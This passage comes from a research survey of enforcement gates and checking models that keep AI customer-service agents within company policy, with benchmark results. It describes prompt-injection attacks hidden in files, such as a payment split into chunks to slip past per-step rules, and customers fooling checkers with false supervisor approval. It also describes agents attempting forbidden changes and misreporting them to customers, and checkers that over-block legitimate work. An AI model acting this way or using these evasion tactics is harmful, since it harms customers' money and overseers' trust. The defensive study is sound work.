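If an assistant refuses every uncertain retry, the customer might never get the money. When the prompt contained the "Candidate recovery key", Luna left 19 of 40 cases unresolved, although the valid key would have made a retry safe. A test that counts only duplicates would give those decisions a perfect score.

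Whether a failed attempt should count towards the limit depends on the action. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues studied, gives users back a free message if it fails. That is fair to the user, but applying the same rule to a timed-out refund would let the agent try again, and it could pay twice. Reserving each call's maximum cost can also block calls that the budget would probably cover. With $5 left, the software refuses a call that could cost $6 but usually costs $1.

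A company can find retry limits that are too low by recording which limit stopped each task and what the employee did next. If staff nearly always repeat the same lookup and it works, the software can safely allow another attempt. If they often discover that a refund had already gone through, a higher limit would have cost the company money.

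## Written policies turned into fixed rules: experiments on airline and retail agents

A retry limit is easy to enforce in software because it is a number. Most company rules, however, are sentences in a policy document, such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and somebody has to turn each one into a check. An engineer can do this by hand, but policies are long and they change. Several research groups have therefore had a language model translate the policy into checks once, before the assistant is deployed, so that ordinary software can enforce them.

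NOMOS, the gate that relies only on tool results and the customer's own messages, gets its rules this way. It is a useful case because Yu and colleagues counted the translation errors as well as measuring the finished gate's results.

### Four passes from a sentence to a rule

NOMOS turns a policy into rules in four passes:

1. Software splits the document into clauses and records where each one came from.
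2. A language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules.
3. Software compares every candidate with the list of tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't work.
4. Software writes out the surviving rules, each with its original sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. People first write a list of conditions that the gate can test, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed". The model can choose only which tools to block and under which condition from the list. An earlier version let the model write rules more freely, but some came out backwards and blocked the permitted case. Because the model's answers vary, NOMOS runs this pass five times and keeps only the rules that appear in most of the runs.

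For the sentence about basic economy, the model picks the condition "the cabin is basic economy" and attaches it to the tool that changes a booking's flights. When the assistant later proposes such a change, the gate looks up the cabin class and blocks the call if the cabin is basic economy.

Some rules are prohibitions, which block a call while a condition is true, and others are preconditions, which block it until a condition is true. If the fact needed to check the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. NOMOS therefore favors preconditions for confirmation and authorization. LeanGuard instead refuses the call whenever it can't evaluate a rule.

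### The rule that blocked authentication

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the agent can only authenticate customers with two of those tools, which look up the user ID, so the rule would have kept every tool blocked in every retail conversation.

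A new employee who is told to authenticate customers before doing anything else will automatically exempt the steps needed to authenticate them. The gate enforces only what the rule states, so the rule has to include that exception. NOMOS detects when it is missing by using a table of which tools can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks a tool that could satisfy the rule's own condition, NOMOS removes that tool from the rule's list. The repaired rule still blocks ten other tools until the customer is authenticated.

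This was one of several kinds of defect:

| What was wrong with the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| It blocked the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It required the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| It depended on an input that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| It needed a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| It applied to every tool, and NOMOS couldn't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
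| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail ones became rules, mostly because five runs over the same document proposed many of the same rules. Merging these duplicates removed 42 airline candidates and 45 retail ones. NOMOS rejected the other 27 airline candidates and 3 retail ones, a few of them because too few runs had proposed them.

The defects still matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks on a second set of candidates, NOMOS produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, of which 8 airline rules and 3 retail rules could never have worked. A stronger model made similar mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer passed an authentication step that the simulated airline doesn't have.

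These checks mostly test one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass and still block each other if each one requires the other's tool to run first.

### Rules that work but mean the wrong thing

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should send them.

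To catch such errors, NOMOS replays recorded conversations of an agent with no gate and calculates how often each rule would have refused a call in the conversations that ended correctly. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, so NOMOS flagged it. The same condition, attached to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, would have refused none of 44 calls, so NOMOS kept the condition there.

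In the replay, NOMOS flags a rule only if it would refuse at least 90% of the calls to a tool, so it missed a subtler error in the basic economy rule. The airline's policy lets customers upgrade the cabin on a basic economy booking if they keep the same flights, but the tool for changing flights also handles upgrades, so the rule blocks both. Yu and colleagues found the error when they reviewed a sample of refusals, and their own hand-written rules contain it too.

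So a person who knows the policy still has to read the resulting rules. This should take less than an hour, since there are ten rules for the airline and five for the shop, each printed beside its source sentence.

### What changed on airline and retail tasks

Yu and colleagues ran each τ²-bench airline task five times and each retail task four times, with and without the gate. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model that a company can run on its own machines, played both the agent and the customer. To count violations, the researchers replayed the data-changing calls against a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. The gate's own rules would not have worked for this, because they would flag almost none of the calls the gate had allowed.

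| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations, if each change needs its own "yes" | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Violation rate, if one "yes" covers a list of changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed, average attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
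| Tasks completed in every attempt | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

The second and third rows differ in how they interpret one clause. Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Suppose the agent proposes to move a customer's flight and add a bag, and the customer says yes. On the strict reading, the agent can move the flight but has to ask again about the bag, while on the looser reading the "yes" covers both changes. An employee would probably take one "yes" for both, so 36.8% is the fairer baseline for the airline, and the gate still reduces it to 2.6%.

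The gate also blocked 226 of the airline agent's attempted changes, and the number that went through fell by two thirds. The gate is meant to block forbidden changes, but an agent can also succeed at many of the airline tasks by doing nothing, evidently because the right outcome is to refuse the customer's request. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, the gate raised the agent's success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%. The agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change.

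The retail results are better evidence that a gate can reduce violations without stopping the work. Violations dropped from 188 to 40, while the number of changes hardly fell. The small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance. The airline's gain on an average attempt could be too, but its gains when an agent has to succeed two, three or four times in a row are larger than chance could produce.

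Task scores also count some conversations with violations as successes. On the strict reading, 52 of the 239 retail conversations that succeeded without the gate contained a violation, compared with 11 of the 229 that succeeded with it. When only successes without a violation are counted, the gate raised the retail success rate from 41.0% to 47.8%. On the looser reading, the gain is less than one percentage point.

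Most refusals came from the confirmation rule, and some were annoying. In one conversation, the customer agreed to a booking, which then failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, but the gate blocked the retry because the customer's confirmation covered only the first attempt. Instead of asking the customer to confirm again, the agent apologised and passed them to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an agent that retries by itself can end up doing something the customer didn't approve. This is reasonable, but a company could let the original confirmation cover a retry if the request is unchanged and the first attempt definitely failed.

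### How much of the policy the figures cover

The violation rates measure compliance with the hand-written reference rules, not with the whole policy. NOMOS proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. If it misses a clause, nothing enforces that clause, and if the reference rules miss it too, the violation rates don't include breaches of it.

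Yu and colleagues found two gaps in the retail reference rules after having Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 calls. The rules didn't cover refunds to a payment method the policy doesn't allow, or exchanges of an item for the identical item. After they added rules for both, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because NOMOS had no rule for either clause. Claude also objected to 14 calls under clauses that the reference rules still don't cover, such as changing a trip's destination, so the true rates are probably higher both with and without the gate.

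Claude disagreed with the reference rules on 77 calls, about half the sample. The records showed that Claude had the facts wrong in 30 of these and that the reference rules had missed a violation in three. Another 43 were disagreements about how to read the policy, mostly the confirmation clause, and one remained unresolved. The rates therefore depend heavily on interpretation, but the same interpretation applies with and without the gate, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable.

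The paper is a preprint by employees of Corners, the company that built NOMOS. Corners has published the rules, the reference rules and sample logs, but not the software, so outsiders can check whether a rule matches the policy sentence it came from but can't run the system.

### AgentDojo: rules against prompt injection

Unlike τ²-bench, where the customers aren't attackers, AgentDojo tests what happens when an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Its four groups of tasks cover banking, the chat service Slack, travel, and office work with email and files. Each test combines an ordinary request with an attacker's goal. For example, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, but the file also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker first.

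AgentDojo has no written policy for NOMOS to translate, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each group. The banking page became three rules:

- The agent may pay only recipients whom the account holder has named or who appear in the transaction history.
- A new password must come from the account holder.
- The agent may make only changes that the account holder has asked for.

The attack succeeded in 134 of 288 banking tests (46.5%) without the gate and in none with it. Gemma still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the gated tests, but the gate blocked it every time. Success on harmless banking tasks fell from 79.2% without the gate to 70.8% with it, though with only 48 harmless runs in each condition, the drop could be chance. Yu and colleagues had also revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected harmless tasks, so the drop might be larger on tasks they hadn't seen.

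In 8 of the 288 tests, the agent followed the attacker's instruction and the rules did not stop it, because the money went to someone already in the transaction history, which the first rule allows. The third rule should have blocked these payments, but the gate treats any payment to a known recipient as requested. Llama did the same in 11 of 140 tests. In one of them, the user had only asked a question, and Llama sent $40,000 to a known recipient in four payments of $10,000.

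None of the three rules adds payments together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of checking one step at a time, because a series of steps can break a policy even if each step passes its own check. The gate would need to keep a running total, as with the split refunds on order 8812.

The rules can also refuse legitimate payments. In the bill task, the company that sent the bill isn't in the transaction history, and its account number appears only in the file. So does the attacker's number. The rule can't tell them apart, and it refuses both payments. The cost depends on how often honest tasks work like this:

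| Task group | Attacks that succeed, no gate | Attacks that succeed, gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

On Slack, users typically ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent finds the link by reading messages, just as it would find an attacker's link, so the gate blocks it. With the gate in place, the agent completes only one task in seven, which is too few to be useful. A company could sensibly apply this kind of rule to payments and password changes, where the user normally says who or what is involved, but not to a general messaging assistant.

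### Four gates written by hand

A small set of rules can be checked without a language model. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short checks for the τ²-bench airline tasks, covering cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and reading a record before changing it. With these checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a larger repeat, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

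The gates helped because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without returning an error. In 78% of the failures without the gates, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The agent could cancel a ticket against policy and tell the customer that all was well, with nothing in the log to suggest a problem. The simulated shop's tools already check many of their own conditions. When Reddy and colleagues added gates there, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, partly because a coding error made a gate refuse calls that the agent had corrected.

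Nearly all the airline gain came from one gate. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution of the task:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was written by hand from the policy, which a model would also have had to work from, so writing rules by hand doesn't guarantee that they are right. The overall success rate went up, so nobody would have noticed the problem from that figure.

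The cancellation gate worked especially well when a customer lied to get a cancellation the policy forbids. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates and at most once in 16 without them. The gate checks the booking, not the customer's story. But after a refusal the agent still has to work out what to do next, and in another task GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

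Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, and they didn't test whether a firmer prompt would have helped as much. Also, if a gate crashes, it lets the call through. This is convenient in an experiment, but a shop should block a refund when its gate crashes.

Yu and colleagues compared the ten airline rules that NOMOS generated with 16 they wrote by hand, using each set as the gate. The average success rate was 47.6% with the generated rules and 42.8% with the hand-written ones. The differences on repeated attempts could all be due to chance. The comparison covers only one team's hand-written rules, but it suggests that a company doesn't lose much by having a model write the first draft.

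### Guard code generated from a policy

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) had a model write code instead of choosing from a fixed list of conditions. Their IBM Research system, ToolGuard, reads the policy once, writes a checking program for each tool, and runs that program before each call. Code can express conditions missing from the list, but it is harder for a policy owner to review than ten one-line rules.

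According to Yu and colleagues, ToolGuard rewrites each program until it passes tests based on a model's examples of compliance and violation. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests then scores the result. The hand-written tests are important because a model that misreads a clause may make the same mistake in both the program and its tests. Zwerdling and colleagues tried ToolGuard on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench and call their results encouraging but preliminary.

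Companies can already try ToolGuard through a component in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, a developer writes the policies in ordinary language, generates the code once, and reuses it in later runs.

Two papers disagree about whether ToolGuard's programs have access to the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a checking model instead, says they don't. *POLICYGUIDE*, which describes a way to guide an agent through a whole procedure, says they can use the conversation history. Without access, a program can't tell whether the customer said "yes", and most of NOMOS's refusals came from the rule requiring that confirmation. A company can test its own version by proposing a change that no customer has confirmed and checking whether the program blocks it.

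### FORGE: rules about where information came from

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a gate called FORGE that also records how one event leads to another. It keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and result has links to whatever the agent had read before producing it. The policy is in Datalog, a language for stating rules about facts. One rule blocks an email if it goes outside the company and depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, however many steps lie between them:

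$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a) \Rightarrow \text{Deny}(a).$$

Here *a* is the proposed action, which is tainted if it depends on untrusted text, directly or through other events. The same email tool can therefore send a public report but be blocked from sending a secret one. None of NOMOS's printed rules could express this dependence, since they test conditions such as a cabin class or a recipient's name.

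A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee that the translation is right. They check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a source in the policy.

The FORGE experiments on AgentDojo used GPT-4o as the agent and started from a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With that defence alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE, with rules about where each target came from, reduced this to 0.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which forbade important actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, success on harmless tasks was 33.2%. FORGE therefore has the same trade-off as NOMOS, and the choice of rules matters more than the software that runs them.

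### Progent: a new policy for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a company policy. A model uses the user's request to list the tool calls the task should need, and fixed software refuses any other call. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether each change would allow new calls. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove calls, but someone has to approve any change that adds them.

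On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, and Shi and colleagues had the software accept all of these to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack succeeded. On another test, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks, using Gemma both as the agent and to write the lists. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Three quarters of the attacks that still worked were in two bill-paying tasks where the user's request didn't name an account, so a list based on that request couldn't restrict the payment to the right one. NOMOS's rule about known recipients applies however the user phrases the request. The comparison favours NOMOS somewhat, since its creators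 wrote the banking policy and a stronger model might have written better lists for Progent.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. AgentDojo attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time in Shi and colleagues' tests and 25.2% of the time in Palumbo and colleagues'. Results also depend on which tasks are chosen. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier version of FORGE raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected airline and retail tasks, but the gains on the full set are far smaller. Reddy and colleagues likewise found a gain of 30 points on eight selected tasks and 12 on all fifty.

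### Stronger models without a gate

A company that uses a much stronger model can learn little from Gemma's violation rate. Palumbo and colleagues ran three such models on all the airline and retail tasks, four times each. Each pair of figures gives the success rate without FORGE, then with it.

| Model | Airline, average attempt | Airline, all four | Retail, average attempt | Retail, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
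| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 72.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% | 82.9% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% | 74.6% → 77.2% |

Without a gate, these models complete far more tasks than Gemma did with one. A company that mainly wants tasks completed should probably start with a better model if it can afford one. A gate can still help, especially for GPT-5.2 on airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues found a similar gain for the same model, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they ran that experiment only once. But Gemini did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE.

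FORGE blocked at least one call in only 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. Average success in those 33 rose by 31 points.

These are success rates, and a task can fail without a policy violation. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how often the three models broke the airline or retail policy, so we can't compare their violation rates with Gemma's 66.3% or 36.8%. The nearest evidence is that Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked at least one GPT-5.2 call in 43 of 250 conversations, though some of those calls may have been blocked by mistake. All three models in the table also have successors, which may attempt fewer forbidden changes.

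Prompt injection can also succeed less often against stronger models. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with no defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. Even a 6.8% success rate is too high for a bank, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of customers.

### Clauses that need someone to read

Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can decide from the records and the proposed tool call. Many clauses qualify, but one in the airline's cancellation policy qualifies only partly. It lets a customer with travel insurance cancel if the insurance covers their reason. The database shows whether the customer has insurance, but the reason is in the customer's messages.

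FORGE's airline rules parse the customer's words to check whether insurance covers the reason for cancelling. *POLICYGUIDE* describes this approach as reducing the conversation to fixed conditions or keyword matching. A keyword list might recognise "I'm ill" but miss "the doctor says I can't fly until March", and it might wrongly accept "I'm sick of this airline". Yu and colleagues' reference rules don't test whether the insurance covers the reason, so their violation rates don't include cancellations that fail only on that point. Software can enforce the clause reliably once the reason has been classified, but classifying it requires understanding what the customer meant.

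## A second model as the checker: the case for judgement

The airline's insurance clause depends on why the customer is cancelling, for example because her doctor has told her not to fly until March. A company that doesn't want to rely on the agent's reading of her message can add a checking model that reads the conversation and allows or blocks the agent's call before it runs.

Many clauses are like this one. *PolicyGuard*, an earlier paper by the team that built PolicyGuide, splits the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them can't be judged from the tool call alone. By the paper's own classification, ten of the 29 need only a record, such as the list of payment methods in the customer's profile, so checking them doesn't require a model. The other 19 depend at least partly on what somebody said, such as whether the agent asked about travel insurance, or whether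 the customer requested the extra bag or the agent added it.

The team also proved a limit on any checker that doesn't see the conversation. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* everything that happened before it, and *p* the probability that the call obeys the policy, given both. If a checker sees only *A* and estimates that probability, its average squared error is at least

$$E[p(1-p)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)].$$

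The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading everything. The second is the error added by not reading the conversation. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call in two conversations, but the customer said yes in only one of them. *p* is 1 in that conversation and 0 in the other, so the second term is 0.25, the same error as answering "50%" every time. Better code can't reduce this error, because the two calls it sees are identical.

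The proof supports only reading the conversation, and some fixed rules do that too, such as NOMOS's check for the customer's confirmation. A model is more useful for messages like the one about the doctor, where a list of keywords isn't enough.

A second model may also help with cases that whoever wrote a rule did not foresee. For example, NOMOS's basic economy rule blocked cabin upgrades that the policy permits. A model given the whole policy could find the sentence that permits them.

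### How PolicyGuard checks a booking

PolicyGuard uses a checklist for each tool that changes data. A model writes the checklists once from the policy and the list of tools, and a second pass by a model corrects them. The one for bookings includes these items:

- The customer has given a user ID.
- The agent has searched for flights and shown the results.
- The agent has offered travel insurance, and the customer has answered.
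- The customer has confirmed after seeing a full summary.

When the agent proposes a booking, the software holds the call and sends it to the checking model together with the policy, the checklist and the conversation. The model marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. It is instructed to accept facts only from tool results, not from the customer's claims. The checklist is advisory, so the model may pass a call with an unmet item if the policy doesn't require that item in this case. Calls that only look something up go through unchecked.

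If the model blocks the call, it writes the agent one to three sentences about what to do next, such as offering the insurance and then asking for confirmation. This advice seems to save time. On tasks that required a change, PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8 messages to the average conversation, depending on the agent. ToolGuard, the generated guard code from the previous section, returns fixed error messages and added 3.9 to 5.8.

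### Results with three agents

The team ran the 50 airline tasks four times with each of three agents. The checker always used the same model as the agent, so a stronger model can't explain the gains. The table shows pass^4, the share of tasks that succeeded all four times.

| Agent | No checker | Generated guard code | Agent checks itself | Separate checking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 50% | 58% |
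| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | not tested | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | not tested | 60% |

The checking model was the only option that improved all three agents. The generated code stopped 71% to 79% of the data-changing calls it saw, evidently including many legitimate ones, while the checking model stopped 37% to 58%. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it gained four points, compared with twelve when the separate model checked them. The difference is four tasks on one agent, so it is only weak evidence that the checker should be separate.

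Nearly all the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With the checking model, every agent handled all 24 correctly in all four attempts, whereas without it GPT and Gemini each managed 18 and Sonnet 23. On the 26 tasks that require a change, Sonnet went from 13 to 15 and the other two stayed at 5 and 6. The checker prevented forbidden changes without preventing permitted ones, but did little to help the agents finish difficult tasks.

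Across the three agents together, the gain is larger than chance would produce. For GPT alone, it could plausibly be from 2 to 24 points. The gains on other tasks are smaller. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, or one extra task out of 114 in each case.

Two further experiments support judgement. When the team removed the dialogue from the checker's prompt, leaving the policy and the tool results, the checker allowed no changes in 104 runs of tasks that needed one. When they restored the dialogue but removed the policy, leaving only a checklist in which any unmet item forced a block, the checker blocked 60% of calls instead of 44%. It had apparently been using the policy to recognise when a checklist item didn't apply.

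A company with a better agent may gain less. Sonnet, the strongest of the three, improved by 6 points, while the small GPT 5.4 mini improved by 16, from 20% to 36%.

### PolicyGuide: checking the order of a whole procedure

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent proposes to change data, which is sometimes too late. If a customer has no mobile data, the telecom policy requires the agent to confirm that the phone has service, then work through the possible causes in order, and test the connection after a repair. The customer makes most of the repairs on their own phone, so an agent can follow these steps in the wrong order without proposing a change that PolicyGuard would check.

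Kang and colleagues found that 27 of the 50 telecom requirements depend on order in this way, compared with 2 of 43 for airlines and 1 of 28 for retail. They built PolicyGuide for such procedures. A model first turns the policy into a graph, with a point for each required step and arrows to the steps that may follow. Before the agent answers a customer's message, the checking model compares the conversation with the graph, finds the first missing step, and instructs the agent to do it. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph, so the model doesn't have to work it out again for each message.

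The table compares pass^4 for GPT 5.4:

| Tasks | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The telecom result more than triples. The retail gain could be due to chance, as could PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on airline tasks. On the airline tasks that call for a refusal, PolicyGuide scored slightly lower than PolicyGuard (91.7% against 100%).

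Kang and colleagues also tested which parts of PolicyGuide mattered, using 40 of the telecom tasks. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts (pass^4) at 25% of the tasks without help and 32.5% with the graph in its own prompt. The rate was 35% with a separate checking model that had the written policy but no graph, and 67.5% with the complete system. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35%. Much of PolicyGuide's benefit therefore depends on a fixed procedure and a stored position, which don't require judgement. The model decides whether the conversation satisfies each step.

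A conversation can leave the database correct even if its steps were taken in the wrong order. Two of the researchers therefore wrote their own rules for the order of the telecom steps and applied them to 160 conversations per system. With PolicyGuide, 56% of conversations reached the right result in a valid order, compared with 17.5% without a checker and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

### AgentPolicyForge: training a checker on executed calls

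PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide use general-purpose models with long instructions. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, specifically to check tool calls.

They start with simulated business systems that software can reset. One model writes a request that either obeys the policy or is meant to produce a violation, such as a transfer of more than $500 when that is the limit. A second model acts as the agent and proposes a call without seeing the policy. The software runs the call and records what happened. A model that sees both the policy and the result then labels the call as compliant or violating. The checker trains on a balanced set of these examples. The model that writes the requests also keeps a collection of strategies that have worked. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds.

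Running the calls matters because an agent asked to make a forbidden transfer may propose something else, and the label has to describe what it actually proposed. During use, the trained checker receives only the information available before the call runs.

The test has 1,070 cases from kinds of system that also appeared in training, and 304 from other kinds. Half the cases in each set are violations. Every violation uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so the checker can't detect them by memorising a list of forbidden tools. The table gives the result for the familiar kinds first, then the others.

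| What enforces the policy | Violations that ran | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after ten rounds | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% / 13.8% | 15.1% / 19.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% / 17.1% | 28.4% / 31.6% |

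The agent in the first row was Claude Sonnet 5, so a fairly small trained checker stopped more violations than a much stronger model that had to follow the policy while doing the task. But the choice of checker makes a large difference. GPT-6-luna stopped no more violations than the agent on either set and refused many more legitimate requests.

Even after training, about one violation in twelve still ran. That is a poor result for a $500 limit, which one line of code can enforce every time. The researchers used programs that test such rules to help label their cases, and kept a test case only if its program could reach a definite answer. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with complete checks of this kind can use them directly, but they did not compare those checks with the trained checker. They argue for the checker because many policies exist only as text, and somebody has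 to encode a rule before a program can test it. The experiment shows how well a model can check rules without that encoding, but only for rules that happened to be easy to encode.

A checker trained on one collection of systems may not work well on another. On VIOLA, a separate test built from records of several agents working together, the trained checker blocked something in 12 of the 18 records that contained no violation. The sample is small and the measure is strict, because each record has about 15 calls and one wrongly blocked call is enough to count the whole record as a false alarm. Still, a company should test a trained checker on its own work before letting it block anything.

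### Delays and costs

PolicyGuard costs only roughly one or two cents per airline conversation, but the delay is more noticeable. It lengthened the average simulated conversation by 13 seconds with GPT 5.4, 19 with Sonnet and 45 with Gemini. Yu and colleagues' own version of PolicyGuard took 74% more time and made 347 model calls over 250 simulations. NOMOS makes no model calls while the assistant is running.

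A cheaper checker can remove most of the delay. With GPT 5.4 mini checking GPT 5.4, the usual wait for an approved call fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%.

PolicyGuide runs before every reply to the customer, which made conversations take more than five times as long. An average retail conversation went from 35 seconds to over three minutes. PolicyGuide made 7 to 12 checks per conversation, costing 34 to 56 cents. The extra time and cost might be acceptable for a difficult phone repair that an agent would otherwise get wrong, but they make little sense for a simple return, where PolicyGuide hardly improved the result.

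### Errors that the checker and the agent share

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent. If both are the same model and read the same conversation, an error that misled the agent may well mislead the checker too.

PolicyGuard gives two clear examples of calls that the checker wrongly passed. In one, Sonnet claimed that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and the checker accepted this even though the card's balance was too low. In the other, Gemini claimed that a flight existed on a certain date, and the checker accepted that too. The airline's software refused both calls, so neither did any damage. In both cases, the checker had instructions to accept only facts confirmed by a tool.

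Checkers can also apply rules too literally. A customer told Gemini, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", but the checking model blocked the change because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without a checker, but only once with a checker. In another case, the checker blocked the agent and required it to offer insurance again, with its price and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. An employee would understand both customers immediately, so these mistakes weaken the argument that a model will apply a policy more sensibly than a fixed rule would.

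The checklist is partly at fault. When people compared the airline checklist with the policy, they found 34 of the 43 requirements stated exactly, eight stated partly and one missing. The checklist also allowed gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. The checker has the original policy too, but nothing guarantees that it will follow the policy where the two disagree.

Determined customers can still get past a checker. On the 24 airline tasks that call for a refusal, PolicyGuard's pass^4 fell from 100% to 87.5% when customers insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request, though that is still better than the 75% without a checker. In a separate test with manipulative customers, attacks succeeded 20% of the time without a checker, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried ten times against PolicyGuide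 would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, so a model shouldn't be the only protection for another customer's money.

### SOCpilot: policy text, a judge and a rule engine

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways to make a model follow a policy: put the policy in its prompt, have another model judge its output, or apply fixed rules to that output. The assistant in the paper drafts plans for responding to computer break-ins, and a security analyst reads each plan before it is carried out. The data came from 200 real incidents at one financial institution.

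The assistant could choose from five actions, two of which needed approval: disconnecting a machine and restoring it. Adding the policy to the prompt raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans that included an unapproved action from 36% to 87%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 54% to 47%. The rule engine removed 466 such actions from the 800 plans and removed no action that the analysts had taken in the same incidents.

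Barbieri and colleagues rejected the judging model at the design stage, so they have no results for it. They argue that its verdicts could vary between runs and would themselves need auditing. The objection is fair, and PolicyGuard's errors give it some support, but it doesn't show how well a judge would have done on these plans.

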